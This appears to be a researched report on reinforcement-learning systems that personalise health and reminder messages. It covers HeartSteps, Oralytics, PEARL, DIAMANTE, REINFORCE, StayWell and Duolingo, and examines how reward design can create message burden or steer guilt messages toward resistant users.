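A personalized policy can do better by sending planning help to the 90% and guilt messages to the resistant 10%, for an average of (0.9 × 120) + (0.1 × 150) = 123 steps. That is a 14% improvement, all of it from pressuring the people who didn't respond to help. Personalization here sends the worst message to those most likely to have said no, although it usually sounds like a way of respecting differences between users.

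Suppose the designers add a penalty for messages that users dislike, and 60% of the resistant users dislike the guilt message. The message's score for this group becomes 150 − 0.6c, where c is the penalty per dislike, in steps. The system would choose silence only if c were more than 250, which is over twice the number of steps that planning help adds for an ordinary user. With a penalty of 100 steps, the guilt message would still score 90. The complaints would also be easy to overlook, because only 6% of all users dislike what they receive.

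The app can learn to treat resistant users differently without labeling them, as long as it tracks something that tends to identify them, such as whether they ignored the last five prompts. MiWaves already records whether recent engagement is high or low, though it has no guilt message to choose. If Ruth's app tracked engagement and also had a guilt message, it could send her planning help in week one and guilt in week six without a designer having written a rule to do that.

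### Persuasion profiles

The example assumes that a message which is worse on average can be much better for some people. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, found large differences in how individuals responded to persuasive messages. In their first experiment, 179 students rated books, some of which were described as popular, recommended by experts or scarce. Claims of popularity raised the ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41% of participants and clearly below zero for 13%. They found similar differences in a second experiment over three weekly sessions, so a passing mood could not explain them. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the variation.

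Kaptein and Eckles use the term "persuasion profile" for a set of estimates of how strongly each influence strategy affects one person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* distinguishes explicit profiles, based on questionnaires, from implicit ones, based on behaviour. In *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), researchers measured people's susceptibility with a questionnaire and sent 73 participants text messages aimed at reducing snacking for two weeks. Messages that matched a person's profile reduced snacking more than random or mismatched ones.

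Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, tested implicit profiles on 1,129 users of a commercial activity programme. Users had to upload data from a motion sensor they wore, and got an email if they had not done so for three or six days. For some users, a form of Thompson sampling chose whether to add an appeal to expert advice, to what other users do or to an opportunity they might miss. The rest got the standard email, the expert appeal (the favourite in a pretest) or a random mix. An email succeeded if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

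The adaptive emails succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the standard email, which had no added appeal, 25.6% for the random mix, and 24.2% for the expert appeal. These overall differences were not statistically significant. Success declined as users got more reminders, but more slowly with adaptive emails than with the standard email or the expert appeal. The decline was not clearly slower than with the random mix (p = 0.13), so much of the benefit may have come from variety. Kaptein and van Halteren had no access to the activity data, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had moved more.

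The evidence that people differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that a system works better when it learns how they differ. Designers of walking apps are also interested in learning these differences. Švihrová and colleagues describe a message that reports the user's steps, mentions the good weather and suggests taking the dog out. A bandit algorithm selects the ending, which warns that only a few hours are left to reach the day's goal.

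A profile describes how best to persuade a person, whatever the request. Something an app learned while encouraging Ruth to walk could therefore help another company sell her insurance. Implicit profiles are more worrying than those based on questionnaires because an app can build them from ordinary use without Ruth noticing that she is being measured. Using such a profile to exploit one of her weaknesses would fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

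### Learning from one user and from everyone

Most designs combine a user's own data with data from other users. An app that learned only from Ruth would have very little data, most of it noisy, while one that treated all users alike would keep sending her whatever works on the average person. The MiWaves model gives each participant weights that are the sum of a population value and a personal deviation, θᵢ = θ_pop + uᵢ. When there is little data about a person, that person's estimates stay close to the population's. LowSalt4Life 2 also combined population and individual estimates, while HeartSteps learned separately for each user from a starting point based on an earlier study.

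Kaptein and van Halteren give a simple formula for this kind of compromise. If a message has succeeded k times out of n with one person, and its success rate among all users is μ, then

estimated success rate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where M is the number of observations that the group's rate counts for. Suppose planning help gets 70% of users walking, M is 10, and Ruth has walked after 1 of 10 such messages. The estimate for her is (1 + 7) / 20 = 40%, well above her own rate of 10%. After 4 walks in 40 messages, it is (4 + 7) / 50 = 22%.

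Pooling keeps the system, for a while, from drawing hasty conclusions about Ruth from a few bad evenings, but it also means the system takes longer to detect how she differs from other users. What the system learns from others can also be used against her. If guilt has worked on thousands of people who stopped responding, the app can try it the first time Ruth stops, before it has any evidence from her that guilt works.

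How often the system updates also matters. HeartSteps revised its estimates every night, but LowSalt4Life 2 did so only two and four months after a person joined, because participants visited shops and restaurants a few times a week and each calculation cost money. Someone who grew tired of the notifications in week ten would not get a new rule until month four. Until then, the existing rule could respond only to information it already used, such as whether the person had opened the app in the past week.

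### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes a much larger bandit, an algorithm that chooses the language-learning company's daily reminders from a pool of messages that staff write in advance. The algorithm's reward is a completed lesson. To set it up, engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Duolingo's published data record whether the user responded within two hours.

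Two features of the data would have led a simple bandit to choose messages poorly. Some reminders go only to people with a long run of daily practice, who would probably do a lesson anyway, so the engineers compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that new messages work better than familiar ones. A simple bandit would keep sending the best message until it lost its effect, so they lowered the score of any message a learner had seen recently and let the score recover over time.

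Resting a message is a practical remedy for habituation, but the message comes back even if the learner resented it. The same post includes a joke that most readers have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty". In the newsletter Normcore Tech, one user writes that a frequent reminder makes them "feel super guilty every time". Neither remark shows that guilt makes reminders effective, but if it does, the reward will favour reminders that cause it.

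Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the bandit was especially good at bringing back new learners. The company also planned to use what the algorithm had learned to design better notifications. People still write the messages, but the reward can then influence which kinds they write next.

### Personalization or chance

A bandit algorithm can appear to have learned something about a person when it has only responded to random variation. Suppose Ruth goes for a walk on two evenings because her neighbour invites her, and the app happens to have sent a prompt both times. The estimated effect of the prompts rises, so the app sends more of them. A graph of its forecasts may then show weeks of apparent benefit because of that coincidence.

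Ghosh, Kim and colleagues tested whether this had happened in HeartSteps. They had usable data for 63 of the 91 users, and 18 of those had forecasts that favored the same choice at least 90% of the time. For 17 of the 18, the algorithm almost always forecast that a suggestion would help, and for the other, that sending nothing would be better.

The researchers then reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the same users. They kept each person's recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in their steps, but set the effect of every message to zero. Any personalization in these reruns had to be an accident. About 20% of the reruns gave a more extreme count than 18, so the original count could easily have arisen by chance.

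The results differ between the two groups. None of the 500 reruns produced as many as 17 users who seemed always to benefit, which suggests that the algorithm had learned something real about many of them. But every rerun produced more than one user for whom silence seemed better. When an app appears to have learned to leave someone alone, the result may therefore be due to chance, and HeartSteps provides no good evidence that its algorithm learned which users were better off with silence.

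Ghosh and colleagues used the same method to find out which facts about the situation the algorithm had learned from. The results for location and for how variable a person's steps were at that hour went well beyond chance, but those for app engagement did not. Some users seemed to benefit more from suggestions when they had been using the app less, but the reruns produced even more users with this pattern. The test is exploratory and assumes that the algorithm's model of the reward is correct.

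HeartSteps' closest measure of resistance was engagement, so the study is not evidence that a real health app has learned to treat resistant users differently. However, HeartSteps learned from one person at a time, with at most five decisions a day. A small group of guilt-prone users that noise hides in a trial of 91 people would be much easier to detect in data from 200 million reminders.

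## How burden enters the reward and limits the number of messages

If a bandit counts Ruth's steps for only half an hour after each message, its reward leaves out any annoyance that builds up over days, so an extra message carries no penalty. Two programmes have tried to correct this. HeartSteps estimates how much a message sent now will reduce the effect of later ones. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth well, subtracts a penalty from the reward when messages become frequent.

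### Why the immediate reward leads to too many messages

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem in designing the second version of HeartSteps, a 90-day programme for people with mildly raised blood pressure. A suggestion tends to get people walking in the next half hour, but it can also make later suggestions less effective, because people get used to them or find them a burden. An algorithm that counts only the immediate gain may send too many suggestions and end up with less walking overall.

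To keep track of how many suggestions a person has recently had, HeartSteps uses a number called the dose, X. It starts at zero. At each decision point the app takes 95% of the previous dose and adds 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the last decision point:

X(t+1) = 0.95 X(t) + 1 if it sent a suggestion

X(t+1) = 0.95 X(t) if it did not

Both walking suggestions and prompts to get up after long sitting count toward the dose, since either can annoy people. The researchers chose the value 0.95 after analysing data from the first HeartSteps study, where suggestions had less effect on people with a higher dose.

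If the app sends a suggestion at every decision point, the dose climbs toward 20, where the 5% that fades each time equals the 1 that each suggestion adds. If the app then stops sending suggestions, the dose halves in about 13.5 decision points, which is a little under three days at five decision points a day. After two weeks without suggestions, less than 3% of the dose is left.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a suggestion adds 100 steps when the dose is zero and 5 fewer steps for each unit of dose. An app that optimizes only for the next half hour will send a suggestion every time, because the effect never drops below zero. After nine days each suggestion adds only about 10 steps, and the effect keeps shrinking. The table shows the long-run results if the app instead sends suggestions at a share of decision points, chosen at random.

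| Share of decision points with a suggestion | Average dose | Steps added per suggestion | Steps added per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 | 16 |

The best choice here is to send half as many suggestions as the short-sighted app does.

### The HeartSteps threshold

Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a message with the probability that its effect is above zero. HeartSteps replaces the zero with η (eta), an estimate of how much a suggestion sent now will cost in later walking:

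P(send) = P(f(s)·β > η(X))

In the invented example, we can work out η by hand. A suggestion raises the dose by 1, and this extra dose fades by 5% at each later decision point, so it adds up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 units. Each unit reduces the effect of a suggestion sent at that point by 5 steps. If the app sends suggestions at half of the later decision points, the total loss, η, is 20 × 5 × ½ = 50 steps. A suggestion is worth sending only if it adds more than 50 steps now.

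Ruth's app estimated the effect of an evening prompt at 30 steps, with a standard deviation of 40, so under Thompson sampling it had a 77% chance of sending the prompt. If the sampled effect had to exceed a threshold of 50 steps, that chance would fall to 31%.

A real app doesn't know how quickly a user will tire of its messages. Each night, HeartSteps therefore builds a simplified model of the user's future, which assumes that circumstances such as location vary at random and that a suggestion affects later rewards only by raising the dose. The algorithm then compares two totals:

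η(X) = γ [H(X, silence) − H(X, suggestion)]

H is the total of later rewards, given the dose, if the app makes the best choices it can from then on. The discount rate γ makes rewards count for less the later they come. Because one user's data are noisy, the algorithm averages its estimate of H with one from the first HeartSteps study. The reward is the logarithm of the step count, so η is also on a log scale, though the example uses plain steps.

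This is a compromise between a bandit and a method that fully models the long run. Liao and colleagues tested it on simulated users based on the 37 participants in the first study, and 29 of them got a higher total reward than with ordinary Thompson sampling. But the new algorithm also estimated the effects of suggestions more robustly, so the comparison doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

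The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. In all three rounds of these simulations, the best value was 0.9 per decision point. At that rate, a loss one day later counts for 59% of its size, and a loss one week later for less than 3%. In the invented example, this would cut the threshold from 50 steps to about 16 and raise the probability of sending Ruth's prompt to 64%. This lower threshold can help prevent messages from losing their effect through overuse within a few days, but it takes almost no account of the chance that she deletes the app next month.

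Data from the first eight users showed two weaknesses in the algorithm. One person responded strongly at first, then less and less, but the algorithm took about six days to start lowering the probability of sending a message. Another person did not respond, and the estimated effect of messages on them dropped below zero, yet the probability stayed between 20% and 40%. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too high for a programme meant for long-term use, and they were revising the algorithm. The later version would have lowered the probability to 20% in a case like this.

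### Moments when the app must stay silent

When the user is unavailable, for example while driving, HeartSteps sends nothing and doesn't weigh costs against benefits. Liao and colleagues define these moments as those when sending nothing is the only feasible or ethical option. This rule is stricter than a cost, which a large enough expected benefit can outweigh.

The nightly model also includes availability. It assumes that the user is equally likely to be available at every future decision point, based on how often they have been available so far, and therefore that sending messages doesn't change availability. That is reasonable when people are unavailable because they are driving, but less so when they have snoozed the app, which also made them unavailable in the first HeartSteps. If Ruth snoozes the app for 12 hours because last night's prompts annoyed her, a model of this kind would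 treat the snooze as random, even though it is one of the clearest signs of burden in the data.

### The Oralytics cost

Oralytics gets its data from an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, before the user's usual morning and evening brushing times, its algorithm decides whether to send a message. Another part of the system picks the wording at random from messages that include brushing feedback and news of a gift.

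Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version that ran in a clinical trial from autumn 2023 to summer 2024. They expected messages to have delayed effects, but 140 noisy decision points per person were too few to model those effects reliably. They therefore kept a contextual bandit and put the burden into its reward:

reward = brushing quality − cost

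Brushing quality is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus the seconds they press too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Without the cap, the algorithm could increase its reward by getting people to brush for longer than is good for them. HeartSteps has no such cap on step counts.

The cost depends on two averages over the past 14 decision points, or one week. One is the person's recent brushing quality, and the other is the share of decision points at which they got a message. Both give more weight to recent events, so the latest decision point counts for about 11% of the average and the oldest for about 4%. If the app sends a message, the cost is the sum of two parts:

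- 80, if average brushing quality is above 111 and the share of decision points with a message is above 0.5
- 40, if the share of decision points with a message is above 0.8

The penalty is zero when the app sends no message. An earlier paper, *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), misprints the formula so that the second part seems to apply when the app sends nothing, but its text makes clear that only sending a message is penalized.

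The table shows the penalty for sending another message to each of two invented users, a good brusher with an average brushing quality of 120 and a poor one with an average of 60.

| Recent share of decision points with a message | Cost for the good brusher | Cost for the poor brusher |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 80 | 0 |
| 85% | 120 | 40 |

At a 60% message rate, only the good brusher triggers the penalty. Another message to that person would have to add more than 80 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending. It can't do that on average, because someone who already averages 120 seconds can gain at most 60 before reaching the cap. The poor brusher has received just as many messages, but another one carries no penalty.

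The designers believed that frequent messages would annoy people who brush well sooner than people who brush poorly. This makes sense if poor brushers mostly forget and welcome the help, but someone who is tired of the app and ignores every message can look the same as someone who forgets. The reward therefore protects such a resistant user from frequent messages less than it protects someone who already brushes well.

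The cost lowers the reward but doesn't block messages, so the algorithm has to learn from the lower rewards that messages are worth less in that situation. It updates its estimates once a week, using a single model for all participants. That model adds up separate contributions from the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and whether the person opened the app the day before. It has no term for the combination of good brushing and frequent messages, so it can't reproduce the thresholds exactly. Some of the cost that good brushers trigger will also lower the estimated value of messages for poor brushers who get many of them.

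### Where the costs came from

To help choose the size of the costs, Trella and colleagues tried many combinations in 2022 on simulated users based on real brushing data. A cost of zero did worst in every setting, and they planned to set both costs at 100. However, they had programmed the simulated users to become less responsive at the same thresholds that trigger the cost. The simulations therefore show that a cost helps if the thresholds are right, but not whether the thresholds are right for real people.

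In a later pilot with nine participants, people who had recently had more messages tended to brush longer, which suggested that no penalty for sending messages was needed after all. The data also suggested that messages made brushing worse. Trella and colleagues called this result "nonsensical", and it made them less confident in the first finding. They kept the penalties but reduced them to 80 and 40, values that still did well in new simulations.

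A strange result from nine people is most likely random noise, but reactance could also make people brush less after a message. The designers had assumed that a message could never do immediate harm, and their simulated users couldn't react badly to one. The algorithm could still learn a negative effect from real participants' data, but the designers had not tested how well it would work for people who do the opposite of what it suggests.

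Trial data suggest that the cost seldom applied. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that the third quartile of the recent message share was 45%, so in about three quarters of cases the share was too low for any cost to apply. The cost may have helped keep the share low, but Oralytics also sends a message with a probability of only about 30% when the message's estimated effect is zero, which would have kept many people below 50% anyway.

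### Why the messages never stop completely

Oralytics keeps the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%. The upper bound spares every user some messages, but the lower bound prevents the algorithm from learning to stop sending them to anyone. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the bounds are meant to give researchers enough statistical power to answer scientific questions.

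Suppose an algorithm sends Ruth a prompt with a probability of only 1% on rainy evenings. To estimate the effect of prompts on such evenings, researchers commonly weight each observation by one divided by its probability. A single prompt would then count 100 times, and if Ruth happened to walk to the shops that evening, her trip would distort the result. At a probability of 20%, the same prompt would count only five times. Liao and colleagues also give another reason to bound the probability: the algorithm must keep exploring in case people change.

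These are good reasons in a trial, but they don't reduce the user's burden. Over 140 decision points, a lower bound of 20% means someone who never responds can expect at least 140 × 0.2 = 28 messages. If the probability stays at 30%, the expected number is 42. The 2019 HeartSteps design had a lower bound of 10%, which gives up to 45 suggestions over 90 days if the user is always available. The later bound of 20% would double that.

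In Oralytics, people who stopped opening the app could get more messages. For technical reasons, the app could receive new decisions only when the user opened it. Each morning, the algorithm therefore prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so that messages would continue even if a participant never opened the app again. For the first two weeks, the schedule used the data the algorithm had on the participant. The designers considered this data too old after that, so they set the probability of a message at 50%.

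The last eight weeks contain 112 decision points, so someone who opens the app on the first day and never again can expect 56 messages in that time, plus at least five or six in the first two weeks. The total is more than twice the 28 that the lower bound alone implies. The trial's staff were also supposed to text anyone who hadn't opened the app for five days, and to phone them if they still hadn't opened it five days later. The burden penalty in the reward didn't include these texts or calls.

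The schedule kept the trial running when the technology failed or people forgot about the app, as the designers intended. But people who had stopped opening the app to get away from it received more messages. An ordinary health app has less need for a lower bound, because nobody has to estimate the effect of every message. It could stop the messages entirely and let the user turn them back on.

### Messages that wear out and recover

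HeartSteps uses one dose for all its suggestions, but a person can be tired of one kind of message and still respond to another. Some newer bandits model this. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) builds on a model called ROGUE ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"). ROGUE describes each kind of message with two numbers, a lasting effect θ and a state x that changes with use. In the simplest version, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the two.

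Suppose, with invented figures, that planning help has a lasting effect of 60 steps and that its current effect is 60 + x. At each decision point the state shrinks to 90% of its previous value, and sending the message also subtracts 6:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) − 6 if the app sends it

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) if it does not

If the app sends planning help every time, x falls toward −60 and the effect falls toward zero. After seven decision points without planning help, the effect is back to about 31 steps, and after 22 it is about 54. An app using this model could send another kind of message, or none, while the effect of planning help recovers.

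After sending a message, the algorithm uses the reward to correct its estimates for that kind of message. It then advances the states of all the messages according to the rule, so the estimated effect of a worn-out message rises during a rest even without new data. Duolingo's bandit rests its reminders too, but their scores recover by a set formula, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm also uses each person's responses to estimate how worn out a message is.

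Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what an ideal system with perfect knowledge would earn. The limit grows roughly with T^(3/4), where T is the number of decision points. With 16 times as many decision points, it is about 8 times as high, so the limit on the average loss per decision roughly halves. The proof assumes that the algorithm already knows how messages lose and regain their effect. With real people, designers would have to estimate this from earlier data and might get it wrong.

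In the same work, Li and colleagues examine the conflict between personal benefit and research by calculating how low the minimum probability of each option can be without preventing researchers from detecting an average effect. Using data from two earlier micro-randomized trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, they found that their algorithm had lower regret than existing methods. Adding these minimums kept statistical power high without increasing regret much. This suggests that some trials could send fewer messages to people who don't benefit, though the researchers tested the algorithm on existing data, not on new users.

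This model assumes in advance that people recover during a pause, although a pause might reveal whether Ruth is tired of a message or doesn't want it. If Ruth refuses evening prompts and the app goes silent for a week, the estimated effect of the prompts rises and the app becomes more likely to send them again. Repeated failures should eventually lower the estimate of the lasting effect. But in the version that Li and colleagues use for statistical tests, that effect is the same for everyone and people differ only in their changing states, so the model has no separate number for Ruth's lasting wish not to get the prompts.

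### Burden that does not reduce the reward

All these methods protect the user's future responsiveness but not her wish to be left alone. In HeartSteps, a suggestion is penalized only if it reduces later rewards. Suppose prompts no longer affect Ruth, whatever the dose. Another prompt then can't make later ones less effective, so the threshold η drops to zero unless frequent prompts also reduce the walking she would do anyway. With an estimated effect of zero, the probability of sending is then 50%, compared with 31% in the example where she still responded a little and the threshold was 50 steps.

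People who do respond can have the same problem. In the table of invented HeartSteps figures, sending a suggestion at 80% of decision points adds as many steps as sending one at 20%. For Ruth, those rates mean four messages a day or one. She might much prefer one, but a system rewarded only for steps would treat the two rates as equally good.

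## What trials of adaptive health messages have found

Researchers have let learning systems choose messages for thousands of people, for up to six months at a time. The results suggest that such systems can get people to walk a little more or take their medication more reliably, at least for a while. They also show which messages the systems sent more often as they learned, which is more relevant to what Ruth's app might do after she says no. There is much less evidence about annoyance and pressure, partly because people who are fed up with an app tend to leave the trial.

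### PEARL

The largest of these trials is PEARL, which Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*. Between February and June 2024 they enrolled 13,463 American adults who used Fitbit, Google's activity tracker, and reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day from the same collection, chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule for another and by a learning algorithm for the third.

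The collection had six themes, based on a theory of what keeps people from being active: ability, perceived benefit, planning, prioritization, physical opportunity (such as having somewhere to walk) and social opportunity. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which a language model had drafted. Each day the algorithm had to send a message on one of the six themes at either 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave it 12 options.

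The fixed rule used a questionnaire that people filled in at the start. Someone who scored low on planning got more messages about planning throughout the study, whatever they did.

The learning algorithm was a contextual bandit that pooled data from everyone in its group. Its reward was the relative change from a person's usual step count before the study to their count in the 24 hours after a message. Each night it predicted this reward for every option. It then chose the option with the highest predicted reward 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random.

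Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The algorithm's inputs included recent ratings, age, weight and the previous day's steps, but its reward did not include the ratings. If people walked more after a message they disliked, the reward still favoured sending it again.

The table shows how many more steps a day the learning group gained than each of the other groups.

| Comparison group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
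|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 (not significant) |
| Fixed rule | +238 | +135 (not significant) |

The random group is the most informative comparison because its members got the same number of messages from the same collection. Compared with no messages, random messages added only 78 steps a day in the first month and 63 in the second, and chance could explain both differences. In the first month, the choice of message therefore mattered more than getting a message at all.

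The results from the second month are less convincing. Lee and colleagues had chosen four comparisons at month two as the trial's main test, and none was significant. The 210-step gain over the group without messages was not one of the four. The journal version (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), accepted in August, has the same main figures.

The gains are also small compared with the change in the control group, which received no messages and went from about 5,600 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month. Part of that increase may be due to spring weather, and part may be due to choosing people who had just had an inactive month, since many of them would have become more active anyway. The learning algorithm added 296 steps, or roughly three minutes of walking. Lee and colleagues argue that even this could matter across a large population if it lasted.

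Compared with random selection, the algorithm sent 10% more messages about ability and 7% more in the afternoon. It favoured messages about perceived benefit and planning at first, and about ability later. Users also rated the ability messages well, so the messages that raised the reward were largely ones that people liked. The fixed rule, by contrast, sent more messages about physical opportunity, which got the worst ratings, apparently because many of them were useful only to people with pavements or stairs nearby.

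These shifts look too small to produce 218 extra steps a day. Matching messages to individuals may have caused most of the increase, or chance may have inflated the first month's result. Outside researchers can't easily find out which, because the company owns the data.

### DIAMANTE

In another trial, DIAMANTE, the learning system could choose to send no message, and it learned to do so less often. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports data over 24 weeks from 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, recruited online and from public clinics in San Francisco. One group got only a weekly question about their mood. A second also got daily text messages chosen at random. For a third, a Thompson sampling algorithm chose the messages to try to raise the next day's step count.

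Each day the algorithm picked a feedback message about the person's steps, a motivational message, and a time to send them. It could leave out either message or both.

Aguilera and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. Their estimates give the following picture.

| Group | Steps a day at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Steps a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
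| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The learning group's 19% gain was much larger than the other groups' gains, and the difference in trend was statistically significant. But the learning group also started lowest, and by the end the three groups were within 200 steps of one another. A group that happens to start low will often rise on its own, so the 19% may overstate the algorithm's effect. A linear trend also can't show whether the effect wore off.

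The algorithm left out the feedback message 6.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% under random selection. It left out the motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3%. If the two choices were independent, someone in the random group would have had about eight days without either message over the 24 weeks, and someone in the learning group would have had about one.

This is what one would expect from a reward that counts steps and has no penalty for sending a message. The messages may well have helped on average, in which case it was reasonable for the system to learn to send more of them. But the reward gave no credit for a day without messages, and a person who wanted one could get it only by chance or by texting STOP.

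The wording didn't become harsher. The algorithm sent messages about the benefits of walking 37% of the time, against 25% under random selection, and messages about places and company that make walking easier 34% of the time, also against 25%. Among the feedback messages, it sent a plain report of yesterday's steps more often than random selection did. It told people whether they had reached their goal about as often as random selection did, so it did not learn to focus on failure.

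Aguilera and colleagues did not assess engagement with the messages, so they don't know whether people read them. Some contact was also outside the algorithm's control. If a phone stopped sending step data, the system texted its owner every day, and staff phoned if the gap lasted more than three days. As in Oralytics, a person who stopped using the app without telling the researchers could hear from them more often.

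### REINFORCE and negative messages

REINFORCE is more relevant to the question of pressure, because its algorithm could choose the tone of a message. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. They followed 60 people with type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar for six months, and gave them all electronic pill bottles that recorded the time of each opening. A contextual bandit chose a daily text for 29 of the participants, and the other 31 got no such texts. The bandit's reward was the share of the day's doses that the person took.

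The algorithm could frame a text positively, by mentioning the benefits of taking the medication, negatively, by mentioning the consequences of not taking it, or neutrally. It could also report how many days the person had taken their pills in the past week, refer to loved ones, or add a question to think about.

People who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This estimate calls for some caution because the trial was small and the adjustment roughly doubled the difference. No group got ordinary, unpersonalized texts, so the gain may come from getting a daily text rather than from the personalization.

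The algorithm often chose negative framing at first, then used it less and positive framing more, which is the opposite of a drift toward pressure. A truthful warning about skipped medication could become pressure if sent every day, but it is not pressure in itself.

In the same trial, patients took 81% of their doses on days with a negative text and 76% on days with a positive one. Adherence was highest when negative texts, or texts reporting recent pill-taking, came two days in a row. The algorithm decided who got which text, so it may have sent the negative ones mostly to people with better adherence, or on days when adherence would have been better anyway. A designer who took these figures at face value would warn people repeatedly.

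As the trial went on, more patients also got texts that mentioned loved ones. If Ruth's app tells her that her son will be glad she went for a walk, she might feel encouraged, or she might feel that staying in lets him down.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also compared patients who had missed more than one dose in the month before the trial with those who had missed at most one. Those who had missed more doses responded better to positive texts than the others did, and about equally well to negative ones. In the invented example of the guilt message, guilt worked best on resistant users. This result is weak evidence against that assumption, because only 12 of the patients who got texts had missed more than one dose, and people who forget their pills are not necessarily refusing them.

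The trial report focuses on adherence and gives no results on burden. One of the 29 patients who got texts and three of the 31 in the control group did not complete the follow-up, so the texts did not make many people drop out. All the patients had agreed to take part and got a $50 gift card.

### StayWell

Learning which messages work doesn't always improve a programme. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1,121 adults who used StayWell, a 60-day programme that texts people tips for coping with depression and anxiety. An algorithm chose the tips for one group, a second group got random tips, and a third got none. All three groups got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9, and the algorithm used this rating as its reward.

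Symptoms of depression fell by 25% across the trial and symptoms of anxiety by 24%. The learning group improved slightly more, but the groups did not differ significantly. An analysis that the researchers added afterwards found a benefit over random tips for people with milder depression. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may itself help. Their algorithm also learned from each person separately, which they say may have left it with too little data.

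The algorithm did not learn to leave people alone more often, even though its reward was a mood rating, which might seem to protect users better than a step count does. A tip that annoys someone could lower their mood, and so the reward. The algorithm could choose to send no tip, and did so on about 8.2 days per person, compared with 8.4 under random selection. The averages for the six kinds of tip were almost as close, though some individuals may have got a different mix.

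There are signs that the extra texts were a burden. People who got no tips answered 81% of the mood questions, compared with 76% in the random group and 74% in the learning group. The researchers also varied how often people got an automatic comment on their mood rating. Those who got one every time answered less often than those who got one a third of the time (76% against 80%). Both differences are small.

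StayWell did monitor for one kind of harm, using software that alerted staff to words that might indicate danger to the user or someone else. Of its 20 alerts, 19 were false alarms, including one set off by the name San Diego. In the remaining case, a participant answered a tip about improving mood with a remark about dying, and a researcher wrote back to check that the participant was safe and to pass on crisis numbers. This kind of filter can detect an emergency, but someone who merely feels nagged is unlikely to use the words on its list.

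### How long the effects last

The first HeartSteps trial, with 44 adults, gives the clearest evidence that the effect of messages fades. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, the app sent a suggestion at 60% of decision points, half of them to walk and half to break up sitting. The original plan was 40%. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a protocol for a later trial with heart patients, reports that suggestions in the first HeartSteps trial increased steps by 24%, mainly early in the study.

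The HeartSteps team reports in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) that suggestions to walk significantly increased steps over the next half hour, while suggestions to break up sitting had a smaller effect that chance could explain. Half of the messages therefore interrupted people for little measurable benefit, at least in steps taken during that half hour.

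The effect of messages also seemed to fade in two other trials. In a six-week pilot of DIAMANTE with university students, motivational texts increased daily steps, but less so as time went on. ConsultantLive's *Periodic Text Messages Can Improve Daily Activity During Cardiac Rehab* reports that in VALENTINE, a trial with people recovering from heart problems, texts to a smartwatch helped mainly early in rehabilitation. Whether the effect faded in PEARL is less clear. The learning group's lead over the control group shrank from 296 steps to 210, but a separate analysis of the daily counts put the decline at 0.6 steps a day, too little to distinguish from zero.

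Fading matters for resistant users because, as familiar messages lose their effect, rarely tried ones rank higher by comparison in a learning system. In PEARL the rarely tried option was another friendly message on a different theme, but it could be a guilt message in an app that includes one.

### Who is missing from the results

Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 of the 13,463 people they enrolled in PEARL, which is 57%, although the paper reports 68%. Some of the others turned out to be ineligible because they walked more than 8,000 steps a day. But the analysis also required at least seven days with 500 steps or more in each month, which excluded people who stopped wearing the tracker. It kept 59% of the learning group and 55% of the control group, so the groups it compared were no longer quite the randomised ones.

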